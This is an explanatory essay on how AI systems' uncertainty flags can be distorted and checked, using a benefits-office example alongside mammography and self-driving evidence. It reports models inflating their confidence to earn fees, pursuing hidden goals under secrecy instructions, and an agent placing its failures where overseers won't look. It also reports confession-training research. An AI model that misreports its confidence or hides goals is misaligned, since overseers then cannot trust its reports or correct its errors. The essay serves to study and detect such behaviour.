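Strategic flagging means raising or withholding a flag because of its consequences, such as a delay or a mark against whoever raised it. Overconfidence, changed inputs, unclear rules and outdated thresholds also distort flags, but by accident.

An AI system can learn to overstate its confidence in training. If its developer rewarded every finished claim and penalised every handover, training would favour versions that report 92% confidence where earlier ones reported 85%. This can happen without any intention to deceive, just as a model can learn to guess because its tests gave no credit for abstaining.

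The organisation that runs the system has its own reasons to distort flags. If a ministry treats a high flag rate as a sign of poor quality, managers can lower the threshold or rescale the confidence scores until fewer claims fall below it. If the ministry punishes only missed errors, managers can flag nearly everything. Outsiders may also gain from raising the number of flags, since reviewers with too many flags will miss more errors.

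### An agent that earns a fee when the user trusts it

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model a user who can hand tasks to an AI agent over two rounds. With the values from their experiment, each round runs as follows:

1. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance.
2. It reports one of those two figures to the user.
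3. The user either hands over the task for a fee of 0.10 or does it herself, which costs her 0.50 in effort and always succeeds. A completed task is worth 1 to her.
4. If she handed the task over, she sees whether the agent succeeded. If she did it herself, she learns nothing about the agent.

The agent keeps the fee even when it fails at a task. An honest agent always reports the true figure, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it more fees. Agents also differ in ability, and more able ones find more of their tasks easy. The user knows only how likely each type is, and she updates those probabilities after each round.

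Handing over an easy task is worth 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 to her on average, and handing over a hard one is worth 0.05. Doing the task herself is worth 0.50, so she should hand over a task when its chance of success is above 60%. With an honest report, she would know exactly when to do so.

But honest reporting is not an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its strategy. Suppose every agent reported honestly and the user knew it. She would take any high report to mean an easy task and blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then report 85%, collect the fee and fail without losing her trust.

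How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on what a failure would cost it later. Let *δ* be the weight it puts on this round's fee and 1 − *δ* the weight on the next one. A bluff on a hard task earns the fee now but fails 85% of the time. If one failure would end the user's trust, bluffing on every hard task pays when

*δ* > 0.85 × (1 − *δ*)

which means *δ* above about 0.46. Below that, the agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. If its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on all of them, however much it values the future.

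An agent may also report too little confidence. The user sees an outcome only after she hands over a task, so an agent can avoid a visible failure by persuading her not to hand it over. Reporting low confidence on an easy task benefits the agent only if she treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one, because she suspects that many high reports are bluffs. Arghal and colleagues prove that she can treat reports this way in equilibrium only if she believes that honest agents are a minority. Otherwise, the honest agents' reports keep high confidence linked to easy tasks.

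### What a model did in the agent's place

The researchers then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They told it the true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not come from a poor estimate. They tested 100 combinations of user trust and weight on the current fee, and collected 3,999 valid reports.

On 56% of the hard tasks, the model reported an 85% chance of success although the prompt gave the chance as 15%. It reported 98.3% of the easy tasks correctly. The 56% comes from the prompt format that produced the least distortion. Under four other formats, the share ranged from 62% to 86%.

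Even so, the model often bluffed less than the theory predicts, apparently because it predicted the user's behavior poorly. When she was certain to accept a high report, it estimated the chance at 68% on average. It also predicted that it would lose future fees that were in fact safe. A model that predicted the user's behavior better might therefore bluff more.

In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chance of success on multiple-choice mathematics questions. It answered each one twice, once with a plain request for its confidence and once as a player in the game:

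| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy of answers given at 90% confidence or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, mostly because accuracy fell, and the researchers could not explain the fall. The third row matters more for flagging, because once the figures no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones, rescaling can't restore the difference.

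### Why the loss is hard to recover

Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much the user would lose from the measured bluffing. They define the gains from delegation as her payoff with an honest agent minus her payoff with no agent. A user who believes every report loses 68% of those gains. Even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffs, she would still lose about 48% of the gains, or 71% of the original loss.

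A simplified example shows why knowing this doesn't help much. A user has 100 tasks, half of them easy. Without an agent, she earns 100 × 0.50 = 50. With an honest agent, she hands over the 50 easy tasks and earns 62.5, which is 12.5 more.

Now suppose the agent reports 85% on all 50 easy tasks and on 28 of the 50 hard ones, the measured 56%. If she believes it, each of those 28 hard tasks brings her 0.05 instead of 0.50, and she loses 12.6, slightly more than the whole gain. If she knows about the bluffing, she can work out that tasks with a high report succeed 59.9% of the time, just below the 60% needed to make handing over worthwhile. Because she can't tell which of the high-report tasks are easy, she then does everything herself and gains nothing.

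The 68% is an average over many mixes of honest and strategic agents with different abilities. When every agent is strategic, the loss ranges from 36% of the gains, if all the agents are capable, to 562%, if none are. A 562% loss leaves the user far worse off than having no agent. These figures are calculated from the measured bluffing rates, and no real users took part.

### How closely the game resembles a real office

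The prompt told the model that it was strategic, that its report did not have to match the truth and that it should maximise its payoff. The experiment, which tested only one model, is therefore good evidence that a model can exploit this incentive when instructed to, but weak evidence that one would do so unprompted.

In earlier tests by Wang and colleagues, however, raising the stated penalty for wrong answers barely changed the confidence that models reported. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer also made almost no difference. The models seem to have ignored the consequences of their answers, which makes strategic reporting less likely. But a penalty for low confidence might have had more effect than the penalty for errors.

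The benefits office's system doesn't earn a fee for each claim, but its training could have had a similar effect if the developer rewarded finished claims or users' approval. That effect could then appear even if no prompt mentioned an incentive. An office that buys the system may never learn what the training rewarded.

The user in the game sees every failure on the tasks she hands over, so a bluff can damage the agent's reputation. The office is more exposed in this respect, because it reviews only a random sample of its 8,800 unflagged claims and would miss most bluffs.

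### Organisations that flag too much

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) examines how penalties can lead an organisation to report too much. In its model, a bank monitors a transaction and gets an imperfect sign of whether it is money laundering. The bank then decides whether to report it, and the government decides how hard to investigate. The government can see whether the bank reported the transaction, but not how suspicious the bank was. It fines the bank if it proves that an unreported transaction was laundering, but never for a false alarm.

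A bank that has monitored a transaction therefore reports it when

(chance of laundering) × (chance that the government proves it) × (fine) > cost of reporting

If fines are very low, the bank doesn't monitor transactions. At moderate fines, it monitors them and reports only those that look suspicious. At high fines, it reports everything, so the government learns no more than it would from no reports. Prosecutions fall back to what they would be without fines, and society is worse off than without them because the bank has also spent money on monitoring and reporting.

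The same could happen if the benefits office fined its supplier $50 for each unflagged error that came to light. Suppose one missed error in six comes to light and each flag costs the supplier 5 cents. Flagging then pays whenever the chance of an error is above

0.05 / (50 × 1/6) = 0.6%

so the supplier would set the flag threshold at 99.4%. If it ended up flagging all 10,000 claims, recall would be 100%, but precision would be only 6%.

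US data fit the model. According to Takáts, the number of suspicious activity reports that banks filed grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while fines rose. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering were stable. The agency that collects the reports complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious. But these are national trends, and a change in prosecutors' priorities could also explain the decline in prosecutions.

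Studies of Italian banks reach different conclusions. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that banks filed more reports after on-site inspections, especially when the authorities followed up, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied 2009 to 2012, after Italy asked banks to judge risk themselves instead of following fixed criteria. They conclude that false alarms probably increased and missed cases fell. They inferred the fall from their model because nobody can directly count undetected laundering. They also cite research that found fewer reports and better information in the Netherlands.

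Pressure to report can lead banks to file many weak reports, but it doesn't always. One possible reason is that an inspector can examine how a bank chooses what to report, whereas a fine for missed cases gives the bank a reason to report more of everything.

Managers may instead want fewer flags, an incentive that could also affect the disengagement counts that companies report when they test self-driving cars. If managers change the settings, engineers can use the decision records to detect it by applying the rescaling and threshold from the previous January to December's original confidence figures. If this produces 1,200 flags but the office raised only 700 in December, the new settings removed 500. The managers may have had a good reason, such as evidence from audits that the old confidence figures were too low, so the office should record who changed the settings and why.

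### Changing only what a flag leads to

To test the system itself, engineers can run the same claim twice and change only the consequences of a flag. One prompt says that flags carry no penalty, and the other says that each flag lowers the system's performance score. For 500 stored claims, the results might be:

| | Flagged with a penalty | Not flagged with a penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged without a penalty | 25 | 35 | 60 |
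| Not flagged without a penalty | 10 | 430 | 440 |
| Total | 35 | 465 | 500 |

In the 45 discordant pairs, the system flagged the claim in only one of the two runs. It flagged 35 of these claims only without the penalty and 10 only with it. If the penalty had no effect, random variation would add flags about as often as it removed them, and the pairs would split roughly evenly. By the exact version of McNemar's test, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 10 would then occur about once in 4,000 tests. If the same penalty reduced flags in the live queue by the same proportion, the office would get 700 flags a week instead of 1,200.

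The result shows that the sentence about the penalty changed the flags, but the model may not have distorted them on purpose. In Moon's tests, even a line about the format of the reply changed how often models abstained. Engineers should therefore add a third version with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

A system may also respond to the penalty by lowering the confidence threshold below which it flags claims, which is the right response if there really is more reason to avoid flags. The confidence figures can help distinguish this from distortion. If the system reports 85% confidence with and without the penalty but flags the claim only without it, it has probably changed its threshold. If its reported confidence in the same claim rises from 85% to 93% when flags carry a penalty, that suggests distortion. Repeating both versions several times shows whether the rise is larger than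 the usual variation between runs.

Finding no difference between the two prompts is less informative, because a system that learned in training to avoid flags might withhold them under both, or it might recognise the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often. Using stored claims from ordinary work makes the test harder to recognise, but a sentence about penalties may still reveal it.

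### Too many claims just above the threshold

If a system benefits from avoiding flags and its training or prompt reveals the 90% threshold, it can avoid them by raising its reported confidence in doubtful claims to 90%. Too many claims would then appear just above the threshold and too few just below it, a pattern statisticians call bunching.

Engineers can estimate how many claims to expect near the threshold by drawing a smooth curve through the counts further away. Over a few weeks, they might find:

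| Confidence | Claims expected | Claims found |
|---|---|---|
| 88% to just under 90% | 150 | 60 |
| 90% to just under 92% | 160 | 250 |

There are 90 fewer claims than expected below the threshold and 90 more than expected above it, which suggests that something moved claims across. Random variation would typically change each count by about 12 or 13 claims, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

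Rounding is a more likely cause, since 90% is a round number. In the mathematics experiment by Arghal and colleagues, 94% of the confidence figures in the game were exact multiples of 10%, compared with 10% after a plain request. Some rescaling methods also give many different scores the same value. To test for these causes, the office can move the threshold to 87% and tell the system about the change. If the cluster stays at 90%, rounding or rescaling probably caused it, but if it moves to 87%, the system is responding to the threshold.

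Small movements across the threshold do little harm. If the 90 extra claims each have an 11% chance of being wrong, leaving one unreviewed has an expected cost of $5.50, compared with $5 for a review, so the total expected loss is $45. If they each have a 30% chance of being wrong, the loss is $900. The bunching test can't distinguish these cases, and it misses a system that raises its stated confidence in doubtful claims straight to 98%. The office needs information other than the system's stated confidence to detect these distortions.

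### Checking against another signal and against outcomes

Engineers can compare a system's flags with how consistently it answers when given the same case repeatedly. Suppose a supplier retrains the system, and engineers pick 400 stored claims on which neither version gives the same answer in more than seven of ten runs. The old version flagged 260 of them, but the new one flags only 150. The new version's answers are still unstable on all 400, so greater consistency doesn't explain the drop in flags.

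Disagreement between two measures of uncertainty is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove deliberate distortion. Retraining could have made the system overconfident by accident. Different measures also contain different information. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a 2026 study of four models, stated confidence and a separate calibrated measure each helped predict when a model would abstain, even after accounting for the other. *I-CALM* (2026) adds that the wording and length of an answer can distort measures based on token probabilities.

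The office can also compare confidence with outcomes across claim types that carry different incentives for flagging. Suppose the contract counts flags on housing claims against the supplier, but not flags on disability claims. Auditors check 200 unflagged claims of each type, all with confidence between 90% and 95%. If the system is calibrated, about 15 in each group should be wrong. The auditors find 16 errors among the disability claims and 36 among the housing claims.

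The difference is too large to be chance, but housing claims may be harder for the system to judge. If older audits show that the system was just as overconfident about housing claims before the contract took effect, the contract is probably not the cause. If the gap appeared afterwards, strategic flagging becomes more plausible, although a new housing rule in the same month could also have caused the gap.

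Outcomes can also reveal unnecessary flags. If the system reports 80% to 90% confidence on flagged claims but turns out to be right on 98% of them, the system or its supplier may be flagging too much. The same pattern would appear if reviewers were approving wrong decisions, so the office should first check their accuracy with seeded cases.

### Scoring rules and their limits

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. If the true probability is *q* and the system reports *p*, its expected Brier score is

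*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The system can't lower the first term by misreporting, and the second is zero only when it reports *q*.

This no longer works if the forecaster cares about the decision that follows. Suppose a developer's training deducts 10 points times the Brier score and another 0.1 points for each flag. On a claim with a true probability of 85%, reporting 90% adds 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 points to the expected penalty but avoids the 0.1 points for a flag. Inflating the figure pays for every claim within

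√(0.1 / 10) = 0.10

of the threshold, so training would push claims between 80% and 90% up to 90%. This is the pattern that the bunching test looks for. Claim 48213 would stay at 62%, because moving it to 90% would add 0.78 points. The scoring rule still deters large distortions, which are the most harmful.

Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that guarantees of honest reporting can also fail when outcomes depend on the decision. The office has a version of this problem because it learns the right answer for every reviewed flag but for only 400 of the 8,800 unflagged claims. For a claim with a true probability of 85%, an honest report leads to a review and an expected Brier score of 0.1275, before any penalty for flags. A report of 90% avoids the flag. Its expected score is 0.13 if someone checks the claim, but the chance of a check is only about 4.5%, so the average Brier penalty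 falls to 0.006.

Multiplying the score of each randomly audited claim by 22 fixes this, since each one represents 22 unflagged claims. The average penalty for reporting 90% then returns to 0.13, and honesty is again the better choice, though only slightly. The multiplied scores also vary a lot, so training on them would need many audited claims.

### Putting the right price on a flag

Penalties on flags discourage the supplier from flagging, while fines for missed errors encourage it, so the office has to balance the two. Since a review costs a tenth as much as an error, each flag should cost the supplier a tenth of the fine it expects for a missed error. If the fine is $50 and one missed error in six is found, the expected fine is $8.33, so each flag should cost the supplier about 83 cents. The supplier already spends 5 cents per flag, so the office could charge the other 78 cents. The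 supplier would then do best by flagging claims below 90% confidence.

Takáts proposes a similar fee for bank reports. His other options are lower fines and a "safe harbour", a period during which banks that report well are exempt from fines. He notes that a fee need not burden the banks as a whole, since the government can return the money to the industry. For its calculation, the office needs to know how often missed errors come to light, which it can estimate by comparing appeals with a random audit.

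Developers can also reward honesty separately from the task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to give its main answer and then a second output, a confession, about whether it followed its instructions. The confession is rewarded only for honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI added this step to a quarter of GPT-5's training runs in the experiment and used another model to judge the confessions' accuracy.

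Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers comparing a confession to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards a model for turning itself in and lets it keep the reward for the original misbehaviour. This removes the reason to hide a violation, but doesn't discourage the violation itself. OpenAI reports that when a confession fails, it is usually because the model is confused, for example when it didn't notice its mistake. A confession might therefore reveal a flag that the model knowingly withheld, but not an error it never suspected. If a developer later used confessions to penalise the main answer, the incentive to hide violations would return.

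### Training a model to report on itself

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested a simpler form of training in *Spilling the Beans*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues in which the model answers a factual question, the user asks whether the answer is true, and the model replies honestly. The model's first answer is correct in half of the dialogues and wrong in the rest.

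The researchers then gave the model longer tasks, with instructions that included a secret goal and an order not to reveal it. In one task, the model had to book flights for visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. When asked directly, the original model never admitted to a secret goal, for an F1 score of 0. The retrained model almost always admitted to it and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where there was no secret goal, for an F1 score of 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the goal, depending on the task.

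The training made the model more willing to confess, but no less likely to pursue the secret goal. It also made the model less likely to follow the system's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, from 72% of the time to 61%. Confessing also meant disobeying an instruction, so this drop may partly explain the increase in confessions. Scores on three difficult benchmarks did not drop significantly once the researchers prompted the model to reason step by step.

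A follow-up by Chaurasia, Tan and Li found more serious damage on ordinary questions. The retrained model got 43% of the factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly wrong, and a model trained with their own version of the method got 48% wrong. They then tried a gentler version that trained the model on mistakes it already made on its own. The resulting model had an error rate of 11%, but it was much less likely to reveal secret goals.

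The damage may be hard to separate from the benefit. Li and colleagues found that the method lost most of its effect when they trained the model only to admit wrong answers, not to produce them. The gentler version did teach the model to produce wrong answers, but they were ones it might have given anyway. Learning to give answers it would otherwise reject seems to be part of why the method works, and is also a likely cause of the errors.

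An office could avoid these errors by keeping the original system for decisions and using a retrained copy only to answer questions about them. Li and colleagues tested this arrangement by giving the retrained model transcripts of the original model's work. The retrained model detected secret goals almost as well as before but recovered fewer details. It was also easier to mislead with a decoy, an innocent-sounding goal included in the instructions as a cover story.

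Strategic flagging would be harder to uncover this way. In these tests, the secret goal was written in the model's instructions, so the model could repeat it. A system that learned in training to report 92% instead of 85% may have no such description to repeat. Li and colleagues warn that their results might not apply to goals acquired in training, partly because a model can learn to pursue a goal without being able to describe it.

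## Whether flagging and logging improve oversight

Even flags that reflect the AI's actual uncertainty are useful only if they help people correct more errors in the same amount of time. A fair test therefore keeps review hours constant and changes only which cases the reviewers see.

### The same hours on flagged and random claims

The benefits office spends 120 hours a week reviewing 1,200 flagged claims, and 360 of those decisions are wrong. If it spent the same time on 1,200 claims drawn at random, reviewers would see 72 wrong decisions on average. Reviewers who caught every error would prevent $18,000 of harm a week with the flags and $3,600 without them. Either way the reviews cost $6,000, so random review would lose money.

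Two other comparisons are easier to make, but both overstate the value of flagging. If the office compares flagged review with no review at all, it attributes the whole effect of human review to the flags. If it compares flagged review with checking all 10,000 claims, it finds a saving of 880 hours, but any method of picking 1,200 claims, good or bad, would save the same amount of time.

Random selection is also a weak baseline. The office already knows that decisions on self-employed people's claims go wrong more often, in 150 cases out of 1,000. If it reviewed all 1,000 of those claims and 200 random claims from everyone else, reviewers would see about 160 errors in the same 120 hours, without anyone measuring the system's confidence. Flagging puts 200 more errors a week in front of reviewers than this simple rule does, compared with 288 more than random selection.

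Keeping records can also reduce errors independently of flagging. If engineers use past reversals to correct how the system interprets back payments, the system might make 550 errors a week instead of 600, before anyone reviews a claim. An office that introduces flags and a log on the same day can't tell which one reduced its errors.

### Routing mammograms by AI score

The strongest field evidence on routing cases to people by AI score comes from breast cancer screening. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every set of breast X-rays. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading.

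*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or below, and two read each that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists were supposed to look at the images first and turn on the marks at the end.

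| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers, diagnosed after a clear screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

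With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened than with ordinary double reading. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 for double reading.

The last two rows needed two years of follow-up. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts of interval cancers. The trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026), gives the rates and sensitivity. Interval cancers are cancers that the screening programme missed, so studying only the women whom radiologists recalled would not have revealed them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The result rules out a rise of more than 20%, the limit that the researchers had set in advance, but the apparent fall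 could be due to chance.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the patient, and finding those also raises sensitivity. There was no increase in low-grade tumours of the earliest stage, which is reassuring. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

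MASAI is weaker evidence about uncertainty flags, because the system scored each examination for cancer risk and did not separately estimate its own uncertainty. The two still overlap, because cancer is so rare in screening that the examinations with the highest scores are also the ones where "no cancer" is least certain. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the riskiest 1.2% of examinations, even though they had instructions to recall these unless the finding was obviously false. Risk and uncertainty differ when an image is blurred or unlike anything in the training data. The system might give such an image a low score with little basis, and only one radiologist would then read it.

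The trial also does not isolate the effect of routing. Radiologists saw the scores and the marks, and the researchers intended the scores to make them more alert in high-risk cases and less likely to raise false alarms in low-risk ones. That help could account for most of the extra cancers detected. To test the routing alone, the trial would have needed a third group in which one radiologist read every examination and a second read a random 7.2%, which would have taken about as many readings as the AI-supported group.

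The procedure for examinations without an AI score is directly useful to other offices. The AI system produced no score for 368 examinations, mostly because of software failures, and these went through ordinary double reading. An abstention therefore gave a woman's images more human attention, and staff did not have to decide on the day how to handle them.

### Tags for confident calls

Germany's PRAIM study came closer to flagging by confidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, where 119 radiologists could choose whether to use the AI software. The software tagged highly unsuspicious examinations "normal". If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination clear, the software showed an alert prompting them to look again.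 Examinations in between had no tag, so a missing tag in effect indicated uncertainty.

When at least one of the two radiologists used the software, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did. They also recalled slightly fewer women, though that difference may be due to chance.

The alerts flag decisions made by people instead of machines. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. This is one cancer for every 11 alerts, compared with one for every 160 women in screening as a whole. The alerts' precision may be higher, because some of the 1,156 women whose alerts radiologists rejected may also have had cancer, which only follow-up will show.

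The tags also seem to have shifted radiologists' attention. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for those without a tag and 99 seconds for those in the alert group. Some of the difference would exist without the tags, since clear images are quicker to read. The radiologists still found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged normal.

PRAIM's main weakness is that it was not randomised. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before they decided which software to open. Some read all the tagged examinations with the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the harder ones. This left the AI group with more easy cases, so Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis with one that gave the most weight to comparable examinations. The unadjusted detection rates were closer together than the adjusted ones,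 at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. The adjustment is reasonable and held up under several checks, but it can only correct for differences the researchers knew about.

The study's most striking workload figure, a 56.7% reduction, is hypothetical. It assumes that radiologists don't read examinations tagged normal, but in the study they read all of them.

Non-randomised studies in this field have tended to give the more favourable results. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled five such studies and found 22% more cancers with AI, with a 95% interval from 8% to 37%. In three trials with a randomised or paired design, the increase was 13%, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. They note that one would expect this pattern if hidden differences between the groups inflated the non-randomised results.

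Verboom and colleagues, a Dutch team, tested an uncertainty flag on mammograms, but only on past examinations. Their model outputs a probability of cancer and a separate measure of how certain that prediction is. If the prediction was certain, the model's decision stood; otherwise, the examination went to two radiologists. The team used 41,469 examinations from Utrecht, taken between 2003 and 2018 (The ASCO Post, *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*). Radiologists would have had to read 61.9% of the examinations, and cancer detection and recalls would have stayed about the same as with double reading (*AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*).

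The benefits office uses the same design, but coverage here was far more cautious, at 38%. The radiologists' readings came from the archive, so the test couldn't show how people would behave if their queue contained only cases that were hard for the machine. RSNA's *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation* reports that Verboom has called for a prospective trial.

### California's disengagement reports

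From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to report their handovers, called "disengagements", every year. The state collected this public log for more than ten years and then abandoned it.

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement covered two different events: the self-driving mode switching off because the car's technology failed, and the safety driver taking control because the situation required it. For cars without a driver, it also covered switching off the self-driving mode for the safety of passengers or the public.

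The difference matters for anyone using the reports as evidence about flags. A car that detects its own fault and hands over control is doing roughly what the benefits system does when it defers. A driver who takes the wheel because the car hasn't noticed a cyclist has caught an error the car missed. Suppose two companies each report 100 disengagements. At the first company, the cars initiated 90 and the drivers 10, while at the second, the cars initiated 10 and the drivers 90. The first company's cars are much better at detecting problems, but the totals are the same. If the second company improved its cars' self-monitoring, its total might even go up.

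The totals also depended on the roads and the drivers. A company that tests in city traffic and tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tests on empty roads with drivers who are slower to intervene, even if both use the same software. The California DMV's February 2026 press release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, says that the reports were not designed for comparing companies and that companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

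The reports left out driving in simulations, on private roads, in other states and under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. By September 2025, Waymo's robotaxis were making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, so the reports increasingly missed the driving that affected the most people.

The February release also proposed to replace disengagements with other measures, and the state adopted new rules on 28 April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced them. Companies now have to report crashes and miles driven for both testing and commercial service, along with three new kinds of event:

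| Event | What counts |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until a person retrieves it or drives it |
| Hard braking | During testing, on roads with a limit of at least 35 mph, a car slows by 3 metres per second or more while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second |

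California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department made the change because the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters had asked for the narrower measure, partly to avoid the work of reporting events unrelated to safety.

The new definition should remove a lot of noise. It also removes one reason for companies to discourage cautious takeovers, which used to raise their totals. But it may exclude takeovers prompted by confident mistakes, which a car's own flags can't reveal. When a driver steps in because the car has confidently misread a junction, nothing has necessarily malfunctioned, so it's unclear whether the takeover counts as a system failure. Reports of hard braking and crashes will catch some of these mistakes, but only after the car has braked hard or crashed.

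Immobilisations are the closest thing on the road to an abstention. The DMV used to learn of them only from the news and social media, as when a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 switched off the traffic signals and left Waymo cars standing in the road. Companies must now report how many minutes the car was stopped, what they tried before sending a person, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether several of their cars stopped at the same time. These fields record how an abstention affected other people, which a count of handovers did not. A benefits office could similarly log how long each claimant waited and what they went without in the meantime.

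California's experience is a good reason not to judge systems by a raw count of handovers. It is weaker evidence about logging in general, since companies could still learn from their own detailed records.

### Robotaxis that ask for remote help

A robotaxi that can't decide what to do may contact a person at a remote centre. A remote assistant advises the car while it keeps driving itself, whereas a remote driver takes over the controls. Requests for advice would be a much better match for the benefits office's flags than disengagements are, because the car itself makes the requests.

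California's new rules set qualifications and training standards for these jobs, but the lists of new measures that the DMV and the State Assembly published don't include the number of requests for advice. A request appears in the immobilisation reports only if advice fails and someone has to drive or retrieve the car. To compare companies, the state would need the number of requests, the miles driven and one definition of a request. Even with these, a low rate could mean that a car rarely needs help or that it rarely detects when it does. Someone would have to check a random sample of trips without requests to find out which, just as the benefits office has to audit unflagged claims.

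### The case against human oversight

Some researchers doubt that people can oversee automated decisions at all. The best-known version of this argument is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them. Green also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because officials and suppliers can point to the person who is supposed to catch the errors, and can blame that person afterwards. He proposed that an agency should have to show that a system is appropriate and that its form of oversight works, and then get public approval, before using the system.

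*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the criticism to agents, starting with workload. A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while also judging the agent's steps, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. After many harmless requests for permission, people approve without looking closely.

The second part of the case is that overseers may lose skill. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening with AI and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Consistent with this, a colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews found that after doctors had routinely used AI to find precancerous growths, their detection rate without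 it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else that changed in between may explain the drop.

Developers often train agents by treating a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is smooth and easy to skim, training will favour smooth summaries over accurate ones, making errors even harder for users to notice. An agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could also place its failures there.

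Sánchez also describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The model is old, but the problem is with how the doctors used it, because they had access to better answers and mostly didn't benefit. This should worry anyone who relies on human review, since a reviewer who can overturn a system's decisions can make them worse.

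Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but say they won't solve the problem. Explanations can mislead people too, they argue, and no screen design will help someone who has been approving requests for six hours. They also reject the idea that people will adapt as they did to search engines, because search engine users don't have to authorise actions.

### What changes when review is selective and measured

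Much of this criticism is about reviewers who approve nearly everything and whose accuracy nobody checks. The benefits office asks its reviewers to decide 12% of claims. The system has got three in ten of those wrong, and the office checks the reviewers' accuracy with seeded cases.

The choice of claims can determine whether a mediocre reviewer helps or does harm. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of the system's errors and wrongly overturn 10% of its correct decisions:

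| | 1,200 flagged claims | 1,200 random claims |
|---|---|---|
| System's errors corrected | 288 | 58 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 84 | 113 |
| Change in the week's errors | 204 fewer | 55 more |

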